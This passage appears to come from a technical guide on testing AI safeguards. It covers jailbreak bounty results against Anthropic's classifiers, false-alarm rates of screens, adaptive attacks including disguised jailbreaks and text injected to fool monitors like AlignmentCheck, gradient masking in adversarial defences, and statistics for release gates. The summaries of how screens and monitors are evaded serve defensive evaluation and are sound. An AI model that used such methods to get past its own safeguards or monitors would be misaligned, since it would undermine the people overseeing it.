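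Training the probe was difficult because each label covered a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would raise the probe's scores on these harmless openings. The team instead weighted each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the average score over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Low-scoring tokens then add little to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. In tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

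To test the complete system, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. The testers had eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

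| System | Relative compute overhead | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% overhead figure means that the new system needs 3.5% of the compute that the previous classifiers needed, not 3.5% of Claude's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the main model's compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same post gives 23.7% for the 2025 system, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which roughly agrees with the 1% estimate.

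The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05% for the production system. But its later implementation of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and the reduction from that rate is about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Anthropic measured the production system's rate over a month in shadow mode, in which the system logged its decisions without acting on them.

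Reporting the vulnerability rates to five decimal places overstates their certainty. If the production system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, there would be a 48% chance of testers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as easy to break as the last generation, the chance would be 12%. The tests also used different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions during the testing. The evidence that the production system uses less compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protects better than the cascade.

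### False alarms when attacks are rare

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals for every 10 million requests. Some of the refused requests may be real attacks, since the paper counts every refusal on production traffic.

As with anomaly detectors, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If a share a of requests are attacks, the screen catches a share r of them and flags a share f of harmless requests, then

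share of alarms that are real = r·a / (r·a + f·(1 − a))

The table assumes that the screen catches 90% of attacks.

| Attacks among requests | Real alarms if f = 1% | Real alarms if f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

In the last row, more than 98% of alarms are false even at the lower false-alarm rate, so a company should not suspend an account because of a single alarm. Test sets usually contain a large share of attacks, so the proportion of real alarms in a test is a poor guide to the proportion in production.

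False alarms also add up over an agent's task. If an agent makes 30 tool calls and a screen checks each result with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm. Lowering the chance to 0.05% per check reduces that share to 1.5%.

Thresholds that look safe on a small sample can cause too many false alarms in use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold based on 100 harmless cases should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the measured rate was 18.7%. In another setting, with only 23 harmless cases, the method did not set a threshold. Even if none of the 23 had caused an alarm, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 12%.

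### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks have defeated many published screens. Developers generally reply that a screen is still worth having as one of several layers of defence. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest combining the probes with measures aimed at the users responsible.

Anthropic bases its case on the effort an attack requires and the quality of the answers it gets. A jailbreak that makes the model reassemble a question and disguise its answer also makes the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attack scores, because a better disguise may preserve more of the model's ability. Experts working outside the bounty programme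 did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed automated tools and a lot of work.

Attackers can also target the screen. Injected text might cause AlignmentCheck to approve a harmful action, so Meta gives it the agent's reasoning and actions but withholds the tool outputs where attackers place their text. In Anthropic's tests, bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks too, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole installed system and having human testers attack it regularly.

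## What a robustness gate tests, and when

Adversarial training, input checks and prompt screens can all stop working when a team retrains a model or changes the code around it. A robustness gate is an automated test that checks for this before a release and blocks the release if performance under attack falls below a set threshold.

### The parts of a gate

A team has to settle five things before it can run a gate. The examples here are for an image classifier.

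| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate | This week's model, with the input checks that will run in production |
| Attack suite | Fifty-step PGD with ε = 8/255, on 1,000 test images |
| Metric | Robust accuracy |
| Rule | At least 45% |
| Action on failure | Keep the current model in production and notify the team |

The candidate should include every component that will handle a request. If the service rounds or re-encodes its inputs, testing the model alone doesn't measure the robustness of the system attackers will face.

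An attack success rate needs a stated denominator. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly and still gets 50 of those right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is also 50% if the team counts all 100 images, but 37.5% if it counts only the 80 that the model classified correctly without the attack.

Blocking a release has a cost too, because the old model stays in production and its training data gets older.

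### Three rules compared

Suppose the current model has a clean accuracy of 82% and a robust accuracy of 50%. The team is considering three rules:

- **Floor:** robust accuracy must be at least 45%.
- **Margin:** robust accuracy may be at most 2 points below the current model's.
- **Joint:** the margin rule applies, and clean accuracy may be at most 1 point below the current model's.

| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Floor | Margin | Joint |
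|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.3% | 49.1% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 83.5% | 46.0% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 78.0% | 52.0% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Candidate B improves clean accuracy but loses 4 points of robustness. Candidate C is more robust but makes 4 more mistakes per 100 ordinary images. The joint rule blocks both candidates, whereas a check on either measure alone would let one of them through.

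The margin and joint rules compare each release only with the one before it, so small losses can accumulate. A model that loses 1.5 points of robust accuracy every week would pass the margin rule each time and fall from 50% to 38% in eight weeks. A floor of 45% would block the fourth release, so the joint rule and a floor work well together. The team could also compare each candidate with its best release of the past year instead of its latest.

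The margin must be larger than the measurement's random error, which depends on the number of test cases. When the team adds a stronger attack to the suite, it should also retest the current model, since a drop in the candidate's score may come entirely from the new attack. The floor may need to change for the same reason.

### Three tiers for conventional models

Running every attack after every change would waste time, so a team can match the test to what has changed.

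| Trigger | Test | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each commit | FGSM on a small fixed set of inputs | A code change has disabled a defence |
| Each candidate model | PGD with many steps | Training has collapsed, or robustness has slipped |
| Before promotion to production | AutoAttack | The PGD test was too weak for this model |

Most commits change code but not the production model's weights. The commit test can run the current model with the new code, or use that code to train a small model for a few minutes. If someone accidentally sets ε to zero in the training configuration, training still runs and clean accuracy rises, but the small model will do badly against FGSM.

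Passing the commit test is weak evidence of robustness, since a model can pass it after catastrophic overfitting. The PGD test needs many steps, because one of Pan's collapsed models passed a ten-step check.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which is designed so that testers don't have to tune an attack for each model. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

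1. **APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which for 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also does this if it has stopped finding better points at the current step size.
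2. **APGD-T** uses the same search with a different loss, and tries to turn the image into each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

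The loss in APGD-T fixes a problem with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let z_y be the model's score for the right class, z_t its score for the target class, and z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on all the scores from highest to lowest. The loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

and it becomes positive when the target overtakes the right class. Suppose the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right class is first and the target is second. The loss is −2/4.5, or about −0.44. A model that multiplies every score by 100 makes exactly the same decisions, and this loss stays at −0.44. Under cross-entropy, the attack's gradient would now depend on probabilities around 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. PGD would then have no direction to move in.

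AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images and 30 of those images are the same, together they break 50. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8.

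### How long the tests take

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) timed AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with one RTX A6000 graphics card. The percentages are the share of images that had survived at each stage. The paper gives no unit for its times, but seconds would be consistent with the number of passes through each model.

| Model | After APGD-CE | After APGD-T | After all four |
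|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 s, 61.2% | 139 s, 58.6% | 548 s, 58.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 74 s, 71.4% | 556 s, 67.8% | 2,449 s, 67.8% |
| XCiT-L12, a vision transformer | 213 s, 59.7% | 1,392 s, 58.2% | 6,046 s, 58.1% |
| ResNet-18 with a defence that hides gradients | 22 s, 35.7% | 193 s, 24.4% | 672 s, 13.5% |

The full suite took 9 minutes for the smallest model and 1 hour 41 minutes for the largest. APGD-CE takes 100 steps, so each step on the ordinary ResNet-18 took about 0.2 seconds for all 1,000 images. At that rate, FGSM would take about 0.2 seconds and 50-step PGD about 10 seconds. Starting a machine and loading the model may well take longer than either attack.

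For a small image model, then, a team gains little by testing each candidate with anything weaker than AutoAttack's first two attacks. Separate tiers become more useful when the model is large or each attack is slow. If an attack on the malware detector took 30 seconds to rewrite each file and check that it still runs, 1,000 files would take more than eight hours on one machine.

### Getting an answer sooner

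Under a floor rule, the gate can stop as soon as a candidate is certain to fail. With a floor of 45% and 1,000 images, that happens once the attacks have succeeded on 551 of them. The last model in the table would have failed after 22 seconds instead of 672. A candidate can pass only after the whole suite has run, so passing takes as long as before.

Leaving out attacks also saves time but risks overestimating robustness. On the first three models, the first two attacks found almost all the failures that the full suite found, in about a quarter of the time. On the fourth, Melis and colleagues would have overestimated the share of surviving images by 11 percentage points without Square Attack. FAB-T found almost no additional failures on any of the four. But it was stronger than APGD-T on one older model in Croce and Hein's study, where 31.2% of images survived FAB-T and 33.6% survived APGD-T,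 so a team that leaves out attacks should run the full suite from time to time to check whether the omission matters.

Choosing attacks for a particular model can make a test faster and stronger. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program that tries many attacks on a small sample, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats. The attacks it found were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast on 14 of 24 models, and considerably stronger on the other ten. The search takes at most 4/3 of the time allowed for the attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also automates the choice, combining attacks like those in AutoAttack to get a high success rate in few steps.

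Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tries to reject weak designs even earlier, while a team is still choosing a model. He and his co-workers call their measure the training rate and survival heuristic, or TRASH:

score = training time per example / expected time for which an example withstands attack

A design fails if its score is above 1, because attacking it then takes less time than training it. For example, if training takes 4 hours on 50,000 images, or 0.29 seconds per image, and an image withstands attack for 0.02 seconds on average, the score is 0.29 divided by 0.02, or about 14.

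The expected time comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Meyers fitted survival models to attacks on five sizes of ResNet, using 100 images for each configuration. On CIFAR-10, the better survival models ranked survival times well, with a concordance of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Deeper networks withstood attack for longer mainly because they took longer to make each prediction.

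As that last finding shows, the score makes a poor release rule because a slower model gets a better score without being harder to fool. Training on twice as many images in the same total time would halve the score, whether or not robustness improved. The thesis also contradicts itself, stating in its discussion that every ResNet configuration meets the minimum requirement and in its conclusion that all of them fail. The score may help a team compare designs on the same data and hardware, but the finished candidate still needs a direct test of robustness.

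### When gradients mislead the test

Some defences make a model's gradients zero, random or otherwise useless to an attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. The model is still easy to fool, but an attack that relies on gradients may fail to find the inputs that fool it. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models from the study by Croce and Hein. The first column of figures shows what the inventors reported, and the others show robust accuracy under each attack.

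| Model | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2018) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Defence A (2020) | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Defence B (2019) | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Defence C (2020) | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

No single attack in the suite is safe to rely on. A gate that used only APGD-CE would have scored defence A at 89.5%, although that defence had no robustness. FAB-T did not reduce defence C's accuracy below its clean value of 79.3%.

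A gate can check for gradient masking by comparing attacks. Square Attack uses less information about the model than the gradient attacks do, so it should usually do worse, as it did against PGD training. Against defences A, B and C, it beat at least one gradient attack by more than 30 points. A small lead is weaker evidence of masking, because Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks on handwritten digits, even against a model with ordinary PGD training.

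Input checks can mask gradients too. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so every gradient attack on the full system would fail. Yao and colleagues therefore extended AutoAttack with a workaround like those attackers use against JPEG compression. For defences that add random noise, Croce and Hein average 20 gradient calculations at each attack step.

### When stored attacks go stale

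Replaying stored adversarial examples against each new model takes only one forward pass per example, but the attacker computed them for an older model. For example, the toy malware detector's score was 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.3, and an attack with ε = 0.1 lowered the probability of malware from 60% to 45% by changing a malicious file from (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2).

Suppose retraining changes the score to x₁ − 3x₂ − 2x₃ + 1.7. The original file still gets 60%. The stored attack now gets 55%, so the detector raises an alarm and the replay test passes. But the third feature now has the opposite effect. An attacker who raises it instead of lowering it produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), which gets 45%, so the new detector is exactly as easy to fool with the same budget.

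Google DeepMind saw a similar effect with Gemini 2.5, which resisted old injections much better than new ones. One reason, according to Lin, is that jailbreak prompts overfit the model the attacker used to find them. His thesis proposes ways to make attacks transfer better, which could let a team generate one set and test several models with it.

A failure on a stored attack still matters because it shows that a known attack works. The team should keep the old examples, label each with the model it came from, and report replay results separately from results on new attacks.

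### When a team tunes to the suite

A team that sees the same test every week will gradually choose methods that pass it, perhaps without intending to. Zhao and colleagues' training method, for example, lost its lead when the test changed from PGD to AutoAttack.

Repeated attempts make a weak candidate more likely to pass by luck. If the chance is 10% on each attempt, a pipeline that retrains with a new random seed after each failure has a 41% chance of getting a weak candidate through within five attempts. The gate should limit retries and record how many there were.

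Even a good fixed suite of attacks misses some adversarial examples. Yao and colleagues' program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more of them than AutoAttack on the ten models where it clearly did better. Testing by a defence's inventors may not find the missing examples either. An earlier team broke 13 defences whose inventors had all tested them with adaptive attacks that were too weak.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack on 1,024 images and repeats 2019 advice from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues to use adaptive attacks, run several different kinds, and check that each one has converged. A simple convergence check is to double the number of attack steps. If robust accuracy falls noticeably, the original test was too short. A team can also keep one attack and some of the test images away from the people who train the model, and replace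 that attack and those images once they have influenced a decision.

### Tiers for language models

A new system prompt, another tool or a different way of formatting retrieved documents can make a language-model product less safe even if the model hasn't changed. The tests therefore need to run after changes like these, not only after changes to the model.

| Trigger | Test |
|---|---|
| Each prompt or configuration change | Replay of past attacks |
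| Each model change | An automated attacker that searches for new attacks |
| A fixed schedule, such as every quarter | Human testers |

Replaying a set of 1,800 attacks takes three minutes if each answer takes 5 seconds and 50 attacks run at once. Because model outputs are often sampled at random, the test should run each attack several times.

The automated attacker needs much more computing power. It should be able to sustain an attack over several messages, as a real attacker would. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to such conversations and estimates how many turns pass before a model becomes inconsistent. A gate could use a similar measure to compare a candidate model with the current one.

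People find attacks that automated searches don't cover, but they take a long time. The attacks they find should go into the replay set, so that each later change can be tested against them with little extra work.

The joint rule works here too, with tasks completed and harmless requests answered in place of clean accuracy. Without those two measures, a model that refuses everything would pass. If an automated grader wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful, a test with 1,000 attacks will show about 20 successes even when no attack worked. A rule that allows no successes would then block every release unless a person checks the flagged answers.

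### Tools

Several open-source tools can run parts of these tests:

| Tool | Use in a gate |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attacks and defences for conventional models, in several machine-learning frameworks |
| RobustBench | Published robust models and their AutoAttack results |
| garak (Nvidia) | Scans language models with large sets of known attacks |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Scripts attacks on generative models, including conversations with an attacker model |
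| promptfoo | Runs prompt tests and attacks from a configuration file, which suits CI/CD |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | Builds evaluations of language models and agents, with custom scoring |

Meyers used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for both attacks and defences. AutoAttack originally had its own leaderboard, but according to RobustBench, only the RobustBench leaderboard is now actively maintained. It lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

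The published models are also useful for testing the gate. If a team runs its attack code on one of them and gets a much higher robust accuracy than the leaderboard lists, the code probably has a fault. The team should pin the version of each tool it uses so that an update doesn't change the results without warning. It should also check when the project last added attacks, because an unmaintained suite becomes a weaker test as attackers learn new methods.

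### Who may override a failure

Sometimes releasing a candidate that fails the gate is the right decision. Suppose criminals are using a new trick to get past the current malware detector. The candidate stops the trick, but its robust accuracy on the standard test is 2.5 points below the current model's, and the rule allows a drop of at most 2. Keeping the current model would leave customers exposed to an ongoing attack.

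The person who decides whether to release a model despite a failed test should be responsible for the harm an attack could cause, and should not have a deadline that depends on the release. In a small company this might be the head of security. The record of the decision should include the reason, the failed result and a date by which the team must fix the problem. The person deciding can also require a temporary safeguard, such as a lower limit on queries or human review of uncertain cases.

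The team should not be able to override certain failures, such as a collapse to almost zero robust accuracy. A test that crashes or runs out of time should count as a failure; otherwise, an overloaded test machine would let every candidate through. The team should also track how often it overrides the gate. If it overrides a third of all failures, either the rule is too strict or people have stopped taking it seriously.

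### Gate records and the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must protect them against attempts to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning. The Act sets no minimum robust accuracy, so the provider has to choose a threshold and justify it.

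Gate records can support that justification. The Act's technical documentation must include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A useful record identifies the model, data and attack code by version, and includes the threat model, the gate's rule, the results and any override. It shows that the provider ran a defined test, but it is weak evidence of robustness if the attack suite is weak.

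Frequent retraining raises another legal issue, because a substantial modification to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment generally don't count as substantial, so a provider that retrains weekly has good reason to describe the retraining process and the gate's rules there.

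These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. Spam filters and malware detectors will usually fall outside both groups, and the Act explicitly exempts financial fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

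## How many test cases a gate needs

A gate measures a model on a sample of cases, so luck affects the result. Suppose the gate requires a robust accuracy of at least 45%. On an unlimited supply of similar images, a weak candidate would score 42% and a good one 48%. The table shows roughly how often the gate would wrongly pass the weak candidate or reject the good one.

| Test images | Weak candidate passes | Good candidate fails |
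|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 24% |
| 300 | 16% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3% |

### The Hoeffding bound

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that works out the number of test cases from the team's release rule. Its basic formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2e²)

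Here n is the number of cases, e is the error tolerance (unrelated to the perturbation budget ε) and δ is the chance of error that the team accepts. With n independent cases, the chance that the measured rate exceeds the true rate by more than e is at most δ.

For a tolerance of 5 points (e = 0.05) and an error chance of 0.01% (δ = 0.0001), the logarithm is 9.21, so the gate needs about 1,842 cases. With the same error chance and a tolerance of 1 point, it needs about 46,000. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases, while cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

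The bound holds for any true rate, so it is pessimistic. A normal approximation gives about 1,400 cases instead of 1,842.

A result within the tolerance e of the threshold doesn't show whether the model meets the rule. With a floor of 45% and a tolerance of 5 points, ease.ml/ci treats any result between 40% and 50% as unknown. The team chooses in advance whether unknown means fail or pass. For a security gate, the team would normally choose fail, but then a candidate with a true robust accuracy of 50% fails about half the time. Reducing the tolerance to 1 point lowers the score needed to pass from 50% to 46%.

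### Why a reused test set gets weaker

Developers learn something about the test set from each pass or fail. As they tune their models to its images, the score may start to overstate how well the models do on new ones.

If the developers never see the results, the correction is small. The team replaces δ with δ/H for H releases, so the chances of error add up to at most δ. With H = 32 and a tolerance of 5 points, the gate needs 2,536 cases.

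If the developers see each pass or fail, the correction has to cover every model they might have submitted. There is one possible first model. The second depends on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second models, then four possible third models, and so on. Over H releases this adds up to fewer than 2^H models, so the team replaces δ with δ/2^H:

n = (H·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2e²)

Reusing one test set for 32 releases takes 6,279 cases at a tolerance of 5 points and 156,955 at 1 point. Each further release adds about 139 cases at 5 points and 3,466 at 1 point. Collecting a new test set for every release would take 2,536 cases each time at 5 points, or 81,152 in total for 32 releases.

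The argument also covers models that train on new data every week, provided none of that data overlaps with the test set. But it assumes that developers learn only whether the model passed. If they also see the score to the nearest percentage point, each test has 101 possible results instead of two, and the same reasoning gives about 31,400 cases at 5 points. The gate should therefore hide scores from developers until the team retires the test set.

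ease.ml/ci counts how often the team has used a test set and raises an alarm when the count reaches H. The team then supplies a new set, and the developers can have the old one for their own experiments. At one release a day, 32 releases last about a month. At one a week they last seven months, by which time a spam filter's test messages may no longer resemble current spam. ease.ml/ci does not detect such drift, so a weekly team may need to replace the set before the alarm.

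Another mode requires a new test set as soon as a model passes. It needs only the smaller correction, δ/H, because every earlier result on the current set must have been a fail. This mode suits a rule that few models meet. In a routine release gate most candidates pass, so the team would need a new set almost every time.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

A margin rule compares the candidate with the current model, so both measurements contribute random error. Suppose both models have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the rule allows a drop of at most 2 points. If the team tests them on different sets of 1,000 images, the gate blocks the candidate about 18% of the time. If it tests them on the same 1,000 images and the outcomes differ on about 100, the gate blocks it only about 2% of the time. Using the same images reduces the error because images on which both models succeed or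 both fail don't affect the measured difference.

The basic method in ease.ml/ci does not use this pairing. It estimates each accuracy separately to half the tolerance, and therefore needs 25,668 cases for 32 releases at 5 points and 641,684 at 1 point. When the models differ on at most a share p of cases, a tighter inequality applies:

n = ln(4·2^H/δ) / (p·h(e/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) − u

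With p = 0.1 and a tolerance of 1 point, this gives about 67,700 cases, a little over a tenth of the original number.

The system can check the share p without labels by counting how often the two models give different answers. People then need to label only those cases, because two identical answers are either both right or both wrong. Renggli and colleagues calculate that 2,188 labels per release would be enough, which takes about three hours at five seconds per label. That figure allows a 0.01% chance of error at each release. Keeping the chance at 0.01% for all 32 releases combined, with developers seeing the results, would take up to 6,770 labels per release.

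*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces labelling by first measuring how often the old and new models disagree, because accuracy cannot fall by more than that share of inputs. If a retrained model changes 0.5% of answers and the team tolerates a 1-point drop in accuracy, the update passes without any labels. In the paper's tests, which mostly replaced only the final layer of a classifier, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case.

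These savings apply to clean accuracy but only partly to robust accuracy, the other half of a joint rule, because two models can agree on every unaltered image while only one of them withstands attack. The team has to attack both models to find out where they differ, though it can reuse the current model's results if it tested that model with the same images and attacks when it was the candidate. Labels are rarely the main expense, since the test images usually have them already.

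### From cases to computing time

A 50-step attack computes 50 gradients per image, so 6,279 images need 313,950 gradient evaluations and 156,955 images need about 7.8 million. The table scales up Melis and colleagues' timings for 1,000 images on one graphics card, assuming those timings were in seconds.

| Model and attack | 6,279 images | 156,955 images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50-step PGD | 1 minute | 26 minutes |
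| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 57 minutes | 24 hours |
| XCiT-L12, 50-step PGD | 11 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| XCiT-L12, AutoAttack | 10.5 hours | 11 days |

Testing to a tolerance of 5 points fits into an overnight run, even for the largest model and the slowest attack. With the same model and attack, testing to 1 point would take 11 days on one card and hold up a weekly release, unless the team splits the images across several cards. Four cards would reduce the time to just under three days.

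For the malware detector, attacking 6,279 files at 30 seconds each would take 52 hours on one machine. A tolerance of 10 points would reduce this to 1,570 files and 13 hours.

### Repeated attempts on a language model

A language model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so the attack success rate depends on how many attempts the test allows. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

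1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts, an example given in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). The chance rises to 98% with the 392 attempts that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) considers. A gate must therefore use the same number of attempts against the candidate as against the current model.

The average success rate per attempt also hides differences between requests. Suppose it is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 60% of requests will succeed at least once in 90 attempts. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, only 1% will. A team should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests that succeed at least once.

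*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites a published result in which Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not say how many of those were harmful, so the share of harmful responses is unknown.

### Attacks that resemble each other

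Hoeffding's inequality requires independent cases, but attack sets often contain many variants of a few ideas. If a model resists one role-play prompt, it will probably resist a reworded version too. A common correction divides the number of cases by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of attacks in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 1,000 attacks in 40 families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test provides about as much information as 294 independent attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, it provides only as much as about 77. Adding new families therefore provides more information than adding the same number of attacks to existing families.

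Ignoring such effects makes error bars too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A test with that fault is only as precise as one with about a third to a sixth as many independent cases. The usual remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole families, or whole questions with all their paraphrases, instead of single attempts. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and the number of cases needed to detect a given difference.

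Choosing among several candidates, such as models trained with different random seeds, adds another source of error, because the winner may have scored highest by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired comparison to more than two models. A team can also retest the winner on new cases.

### When no attack succeeds

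If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound on that rate is the value p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. With no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts with no successes.

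This is far fewer than the about 15,000 cases that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a tolerance of 1 point and the same 5% chance of error. The inequality requires more because it also has to cover rates near 50%, where results vary most.

A rule that allows no successes in 300 attempts would also fail a model with a true success rate of only 0.1% about one time in four. Allowing one success raises the upper bound on the success rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

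Kaur warns against counting every message as an attempt. If a tester sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, the whole conversation counts as one attempt. An automated attacker would have to start 300 separate conversations for the rule of three to apply. If each conversation has 20 exchanges of 10 seconds and 50 conversations run at once, 300 conversations take 20 minutes and 2,995 take over three hours.

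A weak attacker will also produce a clean result, so Kaur recommends trying the attacker on a model that is known to be vulnerable. An old version with a known weakness could serve as that model. Suppose an attacker breaks 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the candidate, the odds that the candidate is acceptable rise ninefold. If it instead broke 85% of acceptable models, the same failure would raise the odds by only half.

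Showing that one version is better than another takes more test cases than putting a bound on either version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful-response rate from 1% to 0.5%. That calculation does not pair the two models' results on the same prompts, which would usually lower the number.

### Stopping early

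A gate with a fixed number of cases saves no time on candidates that pass. Checking the results along the way and stopping when they look convincing is invalid because it raises the chance of a false finding. If a team applies an ordinary 5% significance test ten times as the results come in, that chance rises to about 19%.

A sequential test accounts for these repeated checks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a method from clinical trials that keeps the overall chance of error at 5% by setting a stricter threshold at each check. They tried it on stored results from 206 models that process images and text. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the test cases, and deciding whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one took 63%.

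The saving depends on how different the models are. When two models were more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the test cases, but below 1.2 points it typically needed all of them. Routine weekly retraining probably produces a small difference, so the team should also define a margin within which it treats the models as equal. The test can then stop once it shows that the difference is within that margin.

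Another kind of sequential test allows a check after every case. It works like a series of bets against the possibility that the model is unsafe. Suppose a success rate of 1% or more is unacceptable and the team hopes for 0.1%. The test starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each attack:

- If the attack fails, multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- If the attack succeeds, multiply the score by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

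The model passes when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that a test built from such ratios is equivalent to Abraham Wald's test from the 1940s with his rule for stopping at a bad result removed.

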